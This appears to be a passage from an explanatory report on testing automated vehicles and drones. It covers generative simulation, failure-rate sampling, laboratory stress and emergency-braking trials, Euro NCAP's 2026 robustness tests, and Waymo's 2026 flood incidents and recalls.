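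In February, Waymo presented a far more elaborate generator in *The Waymo World Model* (2026), which produces what a car's cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) would register in a scene that an engineer describes in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a tropical street covered in snow. Engineers can also change the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. NVIDIA describes a similar system, OmniDreams.

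The Waymo model is built on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on videos of events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Because those videos contain no lidar data, Waymo trained the model further to produce it. Engineers could compare the simulated lidar data for an elephant with a scan of a real one, but they may have nothing to compare it with for a tornado. Waymo calls the results highly realistic but gives no measurements. It considers simulations converted from real dashcam footage the most faithful, but these are limited to things that somebody has filmed.

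*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined ten earlier reviews of scenario generation. All ten named validation as a major challenge, since there are no standard measures of a scenario's quality. The survey warns that a language model can write a scenario that reads well but requires a vehicle to move in a physically impossible way.

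### Guarantees, dimensions and realism

Critics object that searching for failures guarantees nothing, whether or not it finds any. Katz, Moss and colleagues accept this for both stress testing and estimates of failure rates, because neither covers every possible scenario. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a property always holds, but only for a model of the system. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs become unmanageable for large systems, so engineers usually simplify the model or verify only part of it.

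Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence even if the search was badly aimed, because their mixed sampling keeps the weights small. Poor aim only loosens the bound. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that broke its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, and plain sampling gave 1.43%. The gain was small because the program's map of the dangerous conditions had missed some of the failures. The bound applies only to the simulated quadrotor, under the assumed distribution of starting conditions.

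In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a hard test yet fail an easier one of the same kind. Testers tend to assume that this does not happen. A good result at the extreme is therefore weak evidence that a car will handle milder cases, much as good results on dry and flooded roads are weak evidence that it will handle damp ones.

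They also argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios don't account for what the vehicle can physically do, and so fail it for crashes it could not have prevented. This criticism is fair for any search that rewards only collisions, but testers can correct the problem. ScenePilot restricts its search to situations that a car could survive, and Warner and colleagues separated out the unavoidable collisions afterwards.

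Importance sampling also becomes harder with many variables, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If a tester shifts each of 200 successive gusts by half a standard deviation, two runs that are one standard deviation apart in total wind differ in weight by a factor of about 1,200. Unless the shift is chosen very precisely, a few runs determine the result.

Delecki and colleagues' diffusion model covered 98% of the failures in an F-16 problem with 1,200 variables. Those variables were closely related, being six sensor errors at each of 200 time steps, and the failures showed no sign of falling into separate kinds. City traffic has many kinds of road user and many ways for them to interfere with one another. The F-16 result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would work at a busy junction.

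The most serious doubt is about the probabilities, because every failure rate from importance sampling or subset simulation, and every claim to have found the most likely failure, depends on the distribution the tester assumed for normal conditions. Aviation has addressed this doubt best. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the models of how aircraft meet came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, and the developers of ACAS X used flight tests to check their simulations. The truck study assumed a noise formula, and Warner and colleagues say they did not examine whether the failures found in simulation carry over to a real truck.

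### What engineers at a carmaker thought

In a review published in May 2026, Song and colleagues examined this kind of research with 21 practitioners at one large car company. The practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five practitioners rated their importance. The two top-rated questions concerned "end-to-end" driving software, in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. Song and colleagues found 17 relevant papers among nearly 1,400 and presented them to the practitioners. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one was about how to tell when testing is complete.

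The practitioners thought most of the methods promising. They already used techniques like subset simulation, but found that even simple situations needed many variables, and they were unsure which ones the published studies had included. They preferred methods that start from real traffic data. They also liked one that calculates the hardest situation a car can still handle, because differences between software versions show up most clearly there.

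They were more doubtful about two methods that used reinforcement learning, the technique behind adaptive stress testing, to make cars break requirements such as speed limits. They questioned whether the resulting scenarios were realistic and found some hard to interpret. They also questioned the realism of a method that alters individual pixels in camera images, since a real camera might never record such a pattern. But they took seriously a strange-sounding paper about printed patterns on a pedestrian's T-shirt, because their own systems had missed people whose clothes blended into the background. Koopman's team had a similar experience with yellow clothing.

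One practical obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives that its tools could not yet search or alter freely. This ruled out methods that change a scenario and run it again. Several published methods also chained together so many programs that the practitioners doubted the methods would fit into their existing tools. The practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, whose reported results come from different systems, scenarios and definitions of failure.

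## What laboratory trials expose and what they miss

Warner and colleagues simulated the truck's sensor with a formula, so they had to assume how large its errors would be. A laboratory trial uses the real sensor, brakes and software. The tester can create an extreme condition that might take years to occur outdoors, repeat it on demand, change one factor at a time, and let the machine fail where nobody gets hurt. But the trial tests the machine only under conditions that somebody chose to include.

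### Raising one condition until something breaks

A step-stress test looks for the point at which hardware stops working, and then for the point at which it never works again. Take an imaginary drone with the same stated temperature range as DJI's FlyCart, −20 to 40 °C. The tester puts it in a climate chamber at 20 °C and proceeds as follows:

1. Raise the air temperature by 10 °C and wait until the inside of the drone has warmed through.
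2. Run a short check that is the same every time, such as spinning the motors and reading every sensor.
3. If the drone fails the check, cool it to 20 °C and run the check again.
4. If it has recovered, go on to the next step up. If not, stop.

The results might look like this:

| Chamber temperature | Check at that temperature | Check after cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C (stated maximum) | Passes | Not needed |
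| 50 °C | Passes | Not needed |
| 60 °C | Passes | Not needed |
| 70 °C | Camera image freezes | Passes |
| 80 °C | Camera image freezes | Passes |
| 90 °C | Motors do not start | Motors do not start |

Above the first threshold, which engineers call the operating limit, the drone stops working but recovers. Here that limit lies between 60 and 70 °C. Above the second, the destruct limit, the drone suffers permanent damage. This limit lies between 80 and 90 °C. The drone's operating limit is therefore at least 20 °C above its rated maximum of 40 °C, and its destruct limit is at least 40 °C above it. If the operating limit had been 42 °C, this drone would still have met its data sheet, but some others from the same production line would probably fail below 40 °C. The tester then repeats the procedure by lowering the temperature from 20 °C, then with vibration, and finally with heat and vibration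 together.

Testing one drone gives only one pair of limits. Each step also ages the drone, so the time spent at 80 °C may have contributed to the failure at 90 °C. The test is better at finding the weakest part (here the camera) than at predicting how long the drone will last.

Accelerated life testing is meant for that second question. Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that wear out electronics, and engineers often describe the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

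speed-up = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy barrier the process must overcome. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a part at 85 °C ages about 26 times as fast as one at 40 °C, so 1,000 hours in an oven represent about three years of use. If the true barrier is 0.5 electronvolts, the part ages only about 10 times as fast, and the same 1,000 hours represent about 14 months. The equation also covers only processes that heat accelerates, which excludes faults like the Patriot's clock error.

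The same stepwise approach works for conditions other than temperature. Norton and colleagues raised the wind speed in their drone tests 5 mph at a time. For ground robots used in emergencies, NIST has developed standard obstacles such as gaps, hurdles, ramps and stairs. ASTM, a standards body, publishes the designs so that different laboratories can build the same obstacles.

Speed is the natural stress for automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react to an obstacle. In tests described in *Automatic emergency braking is improving but not at high speeds yet* (2024), the American motoring club AAA drove older and newer cars towards the back of a soft dummy car at 12, 25, 35, 45 and 55 mph. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. Braking as hard as tyres normally allow, a car needs about 6 m to stop from 25 mph and 31 m from 55 mph, so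 the system has to recognise the obstacle from much further away at the higher speed. AAA made five runs at each of the four lower speeds but only three at 55 mph, where a failure was most likely.

### How little a few clean runs prove

As with miles driven without a crash, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% gives the worst failure rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean runs at 95% confidence:

| Runs without a failure | Worst failure rate still compatible |
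|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few laboratories run a test with a real car 299 times. The table also overstates how much a given number of runs can show, because its figures assume that the runs are independent. Five runs on one evening with the same car and dummy share many of the same conditions.

Near misses in trials provide information, as they do on the road. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a night test of four cars, each driven at 25 mph with dipped headlights towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, whereas their predecessors hit it in all 16 runs of the same test in 2019.

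| Car | Dummy avoided | Closest distance when avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 1.44 to 2.13 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.26 to 0.46 m |
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 1.13 to 1.36 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 1.23 m |

The Tesla's only collision came in its fifth run, at 14 km/h. A tester who stopped after four runs would have given the Toyota and the Tesla the same perfect score, although the distances already suggested which was more likely to hit something. The Honda was more like the locomotive that missed the wagon-sized cube. In two runs it gave no warning and did not brake, and a tester could not have predicted that from its two good runs.

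### Rain from a nozzle

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) is a good example of changing one thing at a time. AAA wanted to know how rain affects the camera behind a car's windscreen. A pump in the car sprayed one litre of water a minute over the whole windscreen, with the wipers on, while the road stayed dry. Each car approached a stationary dummy car in daylight, up to four times at each speed with the spray and four times without. These are the collisions:

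| Car (2020 models) | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA's headline figure for 35 mph is that 33% of runs with spray ended in a collision, against 17% of those without. That is 4 runs of 12 against 2 of 12, and if spray made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time. The results for individual cars are more informative than the average. The Toyota hit the target in five of six runs with spray and in none of eight without, which chance alone would produce about once in 330 tries. Even allowing for picking out the worst of three cars after seeing the results, this is fairly strong evidence that spray affects the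 Toyota, but there is hardly any evidence about the other two.

(AAA's figure for 25 mph, 17%, is a little too kind. It corresponds to 2 collisions in 12 runs, but AAA stopped the Toyota's runs after two collisions to spare the car, so there were only ten.)

Because the spray changed only the view through the windscreen, the measurements also help identify the cause. In its worst run, the Toyota began braking 77 feet from the target, the same as its average without spray, but still hit the target at 22 mph. Since it began braking no later than usual and its tyres were on dry asphalt, the system evidently braked too weakly or released the brakes partway. In a real downpour, the wet road could also have been a cause.

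AAA also tested a fourth car, a Volkswagen Tiguan, and learned only afterwards that its emergency braking relies on radar alone. Spraying the windscreen could not have affected the braking, so AAA left those results out. Outside testers often have to guess which part of a machine they are stressing. The Tiguan's lane-keeping does use the camera, and with the spray on, the car left its lane in all four runs at 45 mph. Across the four cars, a car crossed a lane line in 11 of 16 lane-keeping runs with spray.

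Spray nozzles in wind tunnels break water into droplets whose sizes differ from those of real rain, according to *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation*. The paper describes a full-scale rain system, designed to correct this, in a climatic wind tunnel at Ontario Tech University. Rainfall rate also matters, but *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), from Virginia Tech, found little earlier research that varied it under controlled conditions with moving vehicles.

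Fog chambers are limited by their short length. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as roughly the distance over which fog removes 95% of a beam of light, so the fraction that survives a distance *R* is exp(−3*R*/*V*). A lidar's light travels to the object and back, so the surviving fraction is exp(−6*R*/*V*). For an object 100 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, about 1/400 of the light survives. A 25 m chamber can reproduce that loss with fog thick enough to reduce visibility to 25 m, because the loss depends only on the ratio *R*/*V*. But the thicker fog also scatters more light back into the sensor from the first few metres, so the test exaggerates the glare even though it matches the loss.

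### A reflective jacket in the dark

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) found that reflective clothing was not the easy end of the test range, even though it makes people easier for drivers to see. Working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), they drove three small SUVs at 25 mph towards a dummy on a crossing at night. They tested every combination of two crossing directions, three levels of street lighting and four outfits, plus two conditions with full-beam headlights, for a total of 167 runs.

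The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda never slowed down for a dummy in a reflective jacket, or for one in black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The Mazda's average reduction in speed before impact shows why it was worth testing combinations:

| Outfit | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
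| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With white clothing, the figure was about 34% whatever the lighting. The jacket made the Mazda brake more on an unlit road but less under the lighting level that US guidelines recommend for crossings. A tester who varied clothing only in the dark would have concluded that jackets help. Each figure rests on at most six runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the row of zeros is hard to explain as noise.

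The strips produced the strangest result, because the same two cars sometimes braked for plain black clothing. Strips at the joints help people recognise a moving person, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected a set of separate segments instead. They leave open whether the strips would have the same effect on the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear.

In tests for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), AAA dressed its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, to the American standard for road workers. At night, the Honda Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs, while the Toyota avoided the dummy in all five. Five runs are weak evidence on their own, but another Honda model had the same result on a different track, with the dummy in a different outfit. The clothing did no harm in daylight,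 when the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time.

Tests that change a dummy's appearance may not show how a car would respond to a real person. For this reason, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, chose not to test such changes on a track. Makers train their sensors' software on real people, and standard dummies have carefully specified properties so that the software recognizes them as people. If the outfit changes, nobody can guarantee that the software will still do so, and a car that ignores a dummy in strips might brake for a person wearing them.

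The daylight results weaken this objection, since the Accord stopped for the same dummy in the same high-visibility clothing five times out of five. The night failures involved headlights on reflective material, which would presumably affect a real road worker too, though testing this with a person would be too dangerous.

### What nobody set

AAA ran all its tests on a dry road. It ran the spray tests in daylight, avoiding a low sun, and the night tests without rain. These controls make the results interpretable, but they also mean that no run combined darkness, rain and a reflective jacket, which is roughly what a car encounters when it approaches a road worker on a wet November evening. Kidd and Spivey needed 26 conditions just to cover lighting, clothing and the direction of crossing, and testing each at three levels of rain would have raised the number to 78.

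The cars were also in better condition than most on the road. For the spray tests, AAA used cars with no more than 15,000 miles, checked them for fault codes and cleaned the area around the sensors every morning. For the 2025 tests, it had the wheels aligned and, except on the Tesla, the sensors recalibrated at a dealership. Testers have to do this because poor maintenance might otherwise explain a bad result. But it excludes gradual wear, which researchers then have to study separately, as Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues did at Virginia Tech for the US road safety regulator. AAA did test one form of dirt, by stamping a mixture of dirt and insect remains onto the windscreen in front of the camera, and no car hit the target. The stamp printed the same pattern of spots every time, so the result is stronger evidence about that pattern than about dirt in general.

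A track run lasts well under a minute, so problems that build up over hours of driving, such as heat in a computer or an error in a counter, have no time to appear unless the tester deliberately leaves the machine running.

AAA's trials also left out much of the variation in how people behave. The dummy walked at a constant 5 km/h and did not react to the car. A real pedestrian might stop, run or step back, and each would change what the car should do. The drivers were equally predictable, always lifting off the accelerator within half a second of the warning and never touching the brake. This may have mattered a good deal in the Tesla. Dividing the recorded distances by the recorded times to collision suggests that the car had already slowed to about 30 km/h when automatic braking began, probably because an electric car slows when the driver lifts off. A driver who missed the warning might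 have got a worse result from the same software.

Some conditions missing from laboratory trials are harder to foresee because they are not extreme. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, had its laboratories try about 20 small changes to two standard tests on four cars. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that some systems that scored well in the standard tests braked far less when there was a parked car on the near side of the road or a few traffic cones along the car's path. Turning the target slightly could also have a disproportionate effect. A tester working from a list of operating parameters and their limits would have had no reason to add the cones.

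### Fitting the car to the test

A car that brakes for a pedestrian can fail to brake for one near cones, possibly because the maker developed it against the standard test, which has no cones. Euro NCAP and IIHS publish their procedures in detail so that results are comparable and makers know what to aim for. A maker can use these procedures to improve safety more generally or only to pass the test.

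Kidd and Spivey suspect that the standard dummy encourages narrow design. Palao and colleagues say that evidence from developing the new tests confirmed that makers can optimise a system for a narrow set of test conditions without making it as robust outside them. Neither paper shows that any particular maker did so deliberately. Software that has learned from examples can also be brittle without anyone having tuned it to a test, as the case of the person in yellow clothing showed.

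Known tests also do a lot of good. When IIHS introduced its night test, only 4 of the first 23 vehicles got the top rating, and more than half got the lowest rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The night results for AAA's cars rose from 0 of 16 in 2019 to 12 of 20 in 2025. AAA mentions better hardware and software, and more emphasis on pedestrians from the testing bodies. The improvement seems real, but cars differ in how far it carries over to conditions just outside the test. The Honda and the Toyota both did better than their predecessors with the standard dummy, but only the Toyota kept its gains when the dummy's clothing changed.

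Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has tested cars under more varied conditions. Its test in which the car ahead brakes suddenly used to have four versions, all with the same combination of speeds. It now has up to 77, drawn from eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform in each version, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection.

Suppose that a car does worse than predicted in 8 of the 77 versions. Under the old scheme, a maker could make sure that the four known versions were not among those eight, and no amount of testing on the four would have revealed the problem. If Euro NCAP draws ten of the 77 at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the eight is 69%. A small number of checks can therefore make a false prediction risky, as long as the maker doesn't know in advance which versions will be tested.

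Euro NCAP also adds what it calls robustness layers, which are small disturbances such as a slightly faster target or a slight change in the target's starting position or direction. For each type of collision, it picks one of these at random, and the car has to do at least as well as predicted with the disturbance present.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies exactly which disturbances laboratories should set up, such as a pedestrian who crosses at 8 km/h. Makers can read it too, so they still know the test in advance, but it is now much bigger. That may be good enough, because fitting a system to four versions is easy, but fitting it to dozens with disturbances added must at some point become more work than making it brake reliably. Perez and colleagues, who tried the disturbances on one camera and one radar, concluded that makers could meet most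 of the new requirements by recalibrating their control software, without buying better sensors. Depending on how a maker does this, recalibration could save lives cheaply or just fit the system to the new test.

The incentive to pass the robustness layers is also still weak. About 80% of the points come from the standard range of each test, 10% from more demanding speeds and positions, and 10% from the robustness layers, so a car that fails every layer can collect about 90% of the points. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robustness share to rise in later versions.

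Euro NCAP checks the most extreme conditions least. Darkness can be tested on a track, and Perez and colleagues found that it degraded the camera far more than any other disturbance did but hardly affected the radar. Rain, fog, ice on the sensor and a low sun are much harder to repeat. For these, Euro NCAP accepts the maker's own data from public roads and requires only that the system stay available, not that it perform as well as in good weather. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is not fully independent on these points.

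## What field trials expose and what they miss

A field trial can expose a system to rain, fog and low sun, which are hard to reproduce on a test track, and to many conditions that no tester would have thought to include. But testers can't control the weather or other people's behavior, and they often can't establish afterwards exactly what the conditions were.

### What the road adds

On 20 May 2026, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta during rush hour. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC), was in a driverless Waymo taxi, and a journey that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. According to AJC's *waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a church car park that was under water.

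A car might pass a test of pulling over on a dry track and another of driving through puddles on a wet one. This failure required both a flood and the pull-over manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the car to safety. Testers could foresee each condition, but there are far too many such pairs for anyone to list.

Some of Waymo's recalls suggest similar clashes between sensible rules. In one, cars could drive into construction zones on freeways. Waymo described the remedy to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The new software recognises the zones better and also ranks them differently against other freeway hazards, so poor recognition was evidently only part of the problem.

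An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too soon. Waymo says in the report that it designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles. That rule may have overridden the one requiring the cars to stay stopped for the bus.

Field trials also include other drivers, whose behavior can provide information. Knudsen's car later got stuck under a bridge, in the right-hand lane, while other cars were getting through shallower water on the left. Their progress was good evidence about the depth that an empty test track would not have supplied. Other drivers also react to the car. When a Waymo stopped in a flooded San Francisco street in November 2026, they swerved into deeper water to get round it, whereas a laboratory trial of one car would have recorded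 a safe stop.

A long field trial also reveals the effects of wear, which AAA kept out of its track tests, and what happens when many machines share one fault. The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona were flying much the same mission with the same blind spot. In a laboratory, the second collision would have helped confirm the result of the first.

### The safety driver's attention

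Companies usually begin road trials with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who takes over when the software makes a mistake. Koopman has argued that this protection weakens as the software improves. Having to correct the car every few minutes keeps a driver alert, but after weeks of watching it drive well, the driver may be looking elsewhere when it fails, or may take over without understanding what is happening.

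The danger to the public depends on how often the software fails and how often the driver misses a failure. This table uses invented figures for both.

| Miles between dangerous failures | Chance that the driver misses one | Miles between missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 | 20 million |

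The trial becomes five times more dangerous from the top row to the next, even though the software is 100 times better. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers had about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. If every failure the supervisor missed caused a crash, the supervised car that fails every 1,000 miles would crash considerably more often than an ordinary driver.

Koopman calls this dip the "valley of degraded supervision" and concludes that a company should supervise more strictly as its software goes from immature to moderately mature, even though it is natural to want to relax. With more mature software, a car that detects its own failures and warns the driver in good time can be safe with a less attentive driver. Koopman's curves, like the table, are hypothetical, so a company can't use them to find where its own valley lies.

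Extreme conditions make the problem worse, because a car's failure rate varies with conditions while the driver's trust builds up across all of them. Suppose a car almost never fails on dry roads but fails every ten miles in heavy rain. If it rarely rains, the driver spends nearly the whole trial learning that the car doesn't need supervision.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain on 20 April 2026, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That day, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood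 washed the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Earlier that month, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo elsewhere in the city.

Waymo restricted its cars' operation the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which is normal for software because every car that runs a faulty program has the fault. A recall for a bad batch of brake hoses can include cars that don't have the bad hoses.

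Waymo described the defect in one sentence, saying that on faster roads a car may slow down without stopping when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. It did not give a cause. It also left out the car's speed and the depth of the water, so an outsider could not reconstruct the event on a test track.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where a flooded high-speed road was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars responded to water. NHTSA replied on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo still had to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Ten days later, Waymo said it was working on further software updates. It does not appear to have published a final remedy since.

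### Noticing the water and stopping for it

The San Antonio car detected the water but responded wrongly, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. Training on more pictures of floods would help a car that can't recognise them, but might do nothing for one that recognises a flood and drives in anyway.

Waymo's simulator could already produce a flooded street two months before the accident, so someone had listed flooding as a hazard. Listing it, and even having software that detects it, did not ensure that the car responded correctly.

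There may have been a reason for slowing rather than stopping. Suppose that only one in 100 stretches of water that a car flags as possibly impassable is actually impassable. A car that stops for all of them makes 99 needless stops for each necessary one, and on a fast road a needless stop risks a collision from behind. At 40 mph, with moderate braking of 4 m/s², the car also needs 40 m to stop, so it must judge the water from at least that far away, and the surface of muddy water doesn't show how deep it is. Slowing down gives the car more time to look, but it is only safe if the car then stops when it still can't tell whether the water is passable.

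Later floods produced different behaviour:

| Place and date | What the car did | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | Detected the water, slowed and drove in | Response |
| Atlanta, 20 May, near Morehouse College | Drove in at normal speed | Detection, or judgement of depth |
| Atlanta, 20 May, under a bridge | Took the lane with more water | Judgement of depth, or choice of lane |
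| San Francisco, 18 November | Stopped in one of the few passable lanes | Choice of where to stop, and getting moving again |

The last column is partly guesswork. The descriptions of the Atlanta incidents near the college and under the bridge come from Knudsen's account, and a passenger can't tell whether the software failed to detect the water or detected it and classified it as a puddle. Waymo's logs would presumably show which. Outsiders studying a field failure usually have to rely on the passenger's view and a short statement from the company.

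### Waiting for the next flood

After the San Antonio flood of 20 April, Waymo needed to know how its cars behave at the edge of deep water. It could fill a dip on a closed track to a known depth, raise the level in steps and see where the car stops. But that would be a laboratory trial, probably with clear, still water. For a field trial, Waymo could not flood a public road or recreate the April flood.

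Even the basic facts of a field failure can be wrong at first. A rain test based on early reports of Amazon's drone crashes in Oregon would have targeted the wrong cause. In San Antonio, the best public rainfall figure comes from the airport, but the car was on a road near a creek.

Field trials are also limited because operators withdraw their machines as conditions get worse. By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of severe weather, and San Antonio had been without passenger service since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the outlet that a pause was right in the short term but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need data from such conditions, probably from a lot of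 human-supervised driving.

Keeping a fleet off the road during storms reduces risk but provides no evidence of how the cars would handle them. It also makes a clean record harder to interpret, because a fleet that never drives in floods will have no flood accidents whether or not its software has improved. Navarro and Clayton describe a partial solution. In May, Waymo's cars were driving in San Antonio again, but without passengers. Waymo can gain experience this way with less risk to its customers, though other road users face the same risk.

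The Atlanta storm came a month after the interim remedy and tested whether weather controls could replace a better response by the car. More than 2 inches of rain fell during rush hour, according to AJC. Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that the company's own internal triggers had not taken effect either. One empty car had to be recovered, and Waymo said "a handful" of others were temporarily held up.

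This was a fault in the operating procedure as much as in the software. The procedure was supposed to keep the cars away from water they couldn't handle, but it relied only on forecasts and alerts, and a flash flood can arrive before either. Weather controls also wouldn't keep a car away from a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, but the company did not answer.

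### San Francisco in November

By the autumn, Waymo's cars seemed to stop more readily. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded several parts of San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but cars were still in service that morning.

At about 10:20, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from the manholes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes. By then, a passenger named Edward Frazer had spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city in a car that had pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer get through to Waymo's support line. Waymo paused its service at around 11.

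This doesn't quite show progress since April, even though a blocked lane is better than a car in a creek. The April defect concerned faster roads, and these were city streets, where the cars may always have stopped for water. The roads were also difficult for people, and the fire department rescued two who were stranded in their cars in another flooded part of the city.

As the next storm approached, Waymo paused all service in San Francisco indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). The pause kept passengers from being caught in a flood in a Waymo that day, but it also meant that Waymo learned nothing new about floods.

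### Going to find the snow

Waymo's preparation for winter shows how much easier a field trial is when the extreme condition keeps regular hours. In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company sets out four steps:

1. Break the problem down. Snow can mean anything from a light dusting to a whiteout, on a road that may be ploughed, slushy or icy.
2. Design for the whole range. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and the car reduces its speed and brakes more gently when it detects less grip. Heaters and cleaning devices keep the sensors clear.
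3. Validate it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On a closed course, testers can make the car lose traction on ice, and simulation can supply events such as the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans.
4. Expand the service, with rules for each place about the conditions in which the cars may run.

The steps combine the settings sensibly. Waymo learns what snow is like on the road, creates dangerous moments deliberately on a closed course, and continues testing in simulation during the summer. It could also travel to places where snow lies for much of the winter, and has driven in upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. A flash flood, by contrast, may be gone before a test team arrives.

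The testing method is stronger than the evidence reported from it. Waymo reports driving "tens of thousands of miles" in snow but doesn't say how often the cars made mistakes or the test drivers took over. By the clean-record formula, even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only rule out a rate worse than one in about 17,000 miles. Waymo also used its snow miles to train the software, so they are weaker evidence of how the car will handle something new.

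According to the same account, from October 2025, Waymo's cars already handled rain. Six months later, one of them drove into a flood. Rainfall and the depth of water on the road are different operating parameters, so a car can handle any amount of rain on a road without standing water and still fail to handle a flood. Similarly, a car may drive well in falling snow and on packed snow but still misjudge a drift that hides the kerb.

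### Release in stages and repairs that don't hold

Since no trial will include every extreme, companies release their systems in stages, hoping to meet the remaining surprises while few machines are exposed to them. Waymo began in San Antonio in February 2026 with 60 square miles of the city, which limited how many cars could be caught in the April floods. But a stage tests a system only in the weather that occurs during it, and a two-month stage would have missed the rain, which came in the third month.

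Companies also release software in stages. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in increments between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that it could stop if the new version behaved badly. The chance of finding a fault during a stage depends on how many miles the vehicles drive. At the pace Waymo reported for early 2026, a tenth of its fleet covers about 385,000 miles in a week. A new fault that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 4% chance of appearing in that time. Staged release is good at catching gross errors but will nearly always miss rare ones.

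The school-bus fix did not eliminate the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software. The fix may still have helped. A growing fleet drove for nearly a year after that date, so most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate per mile had dropped.

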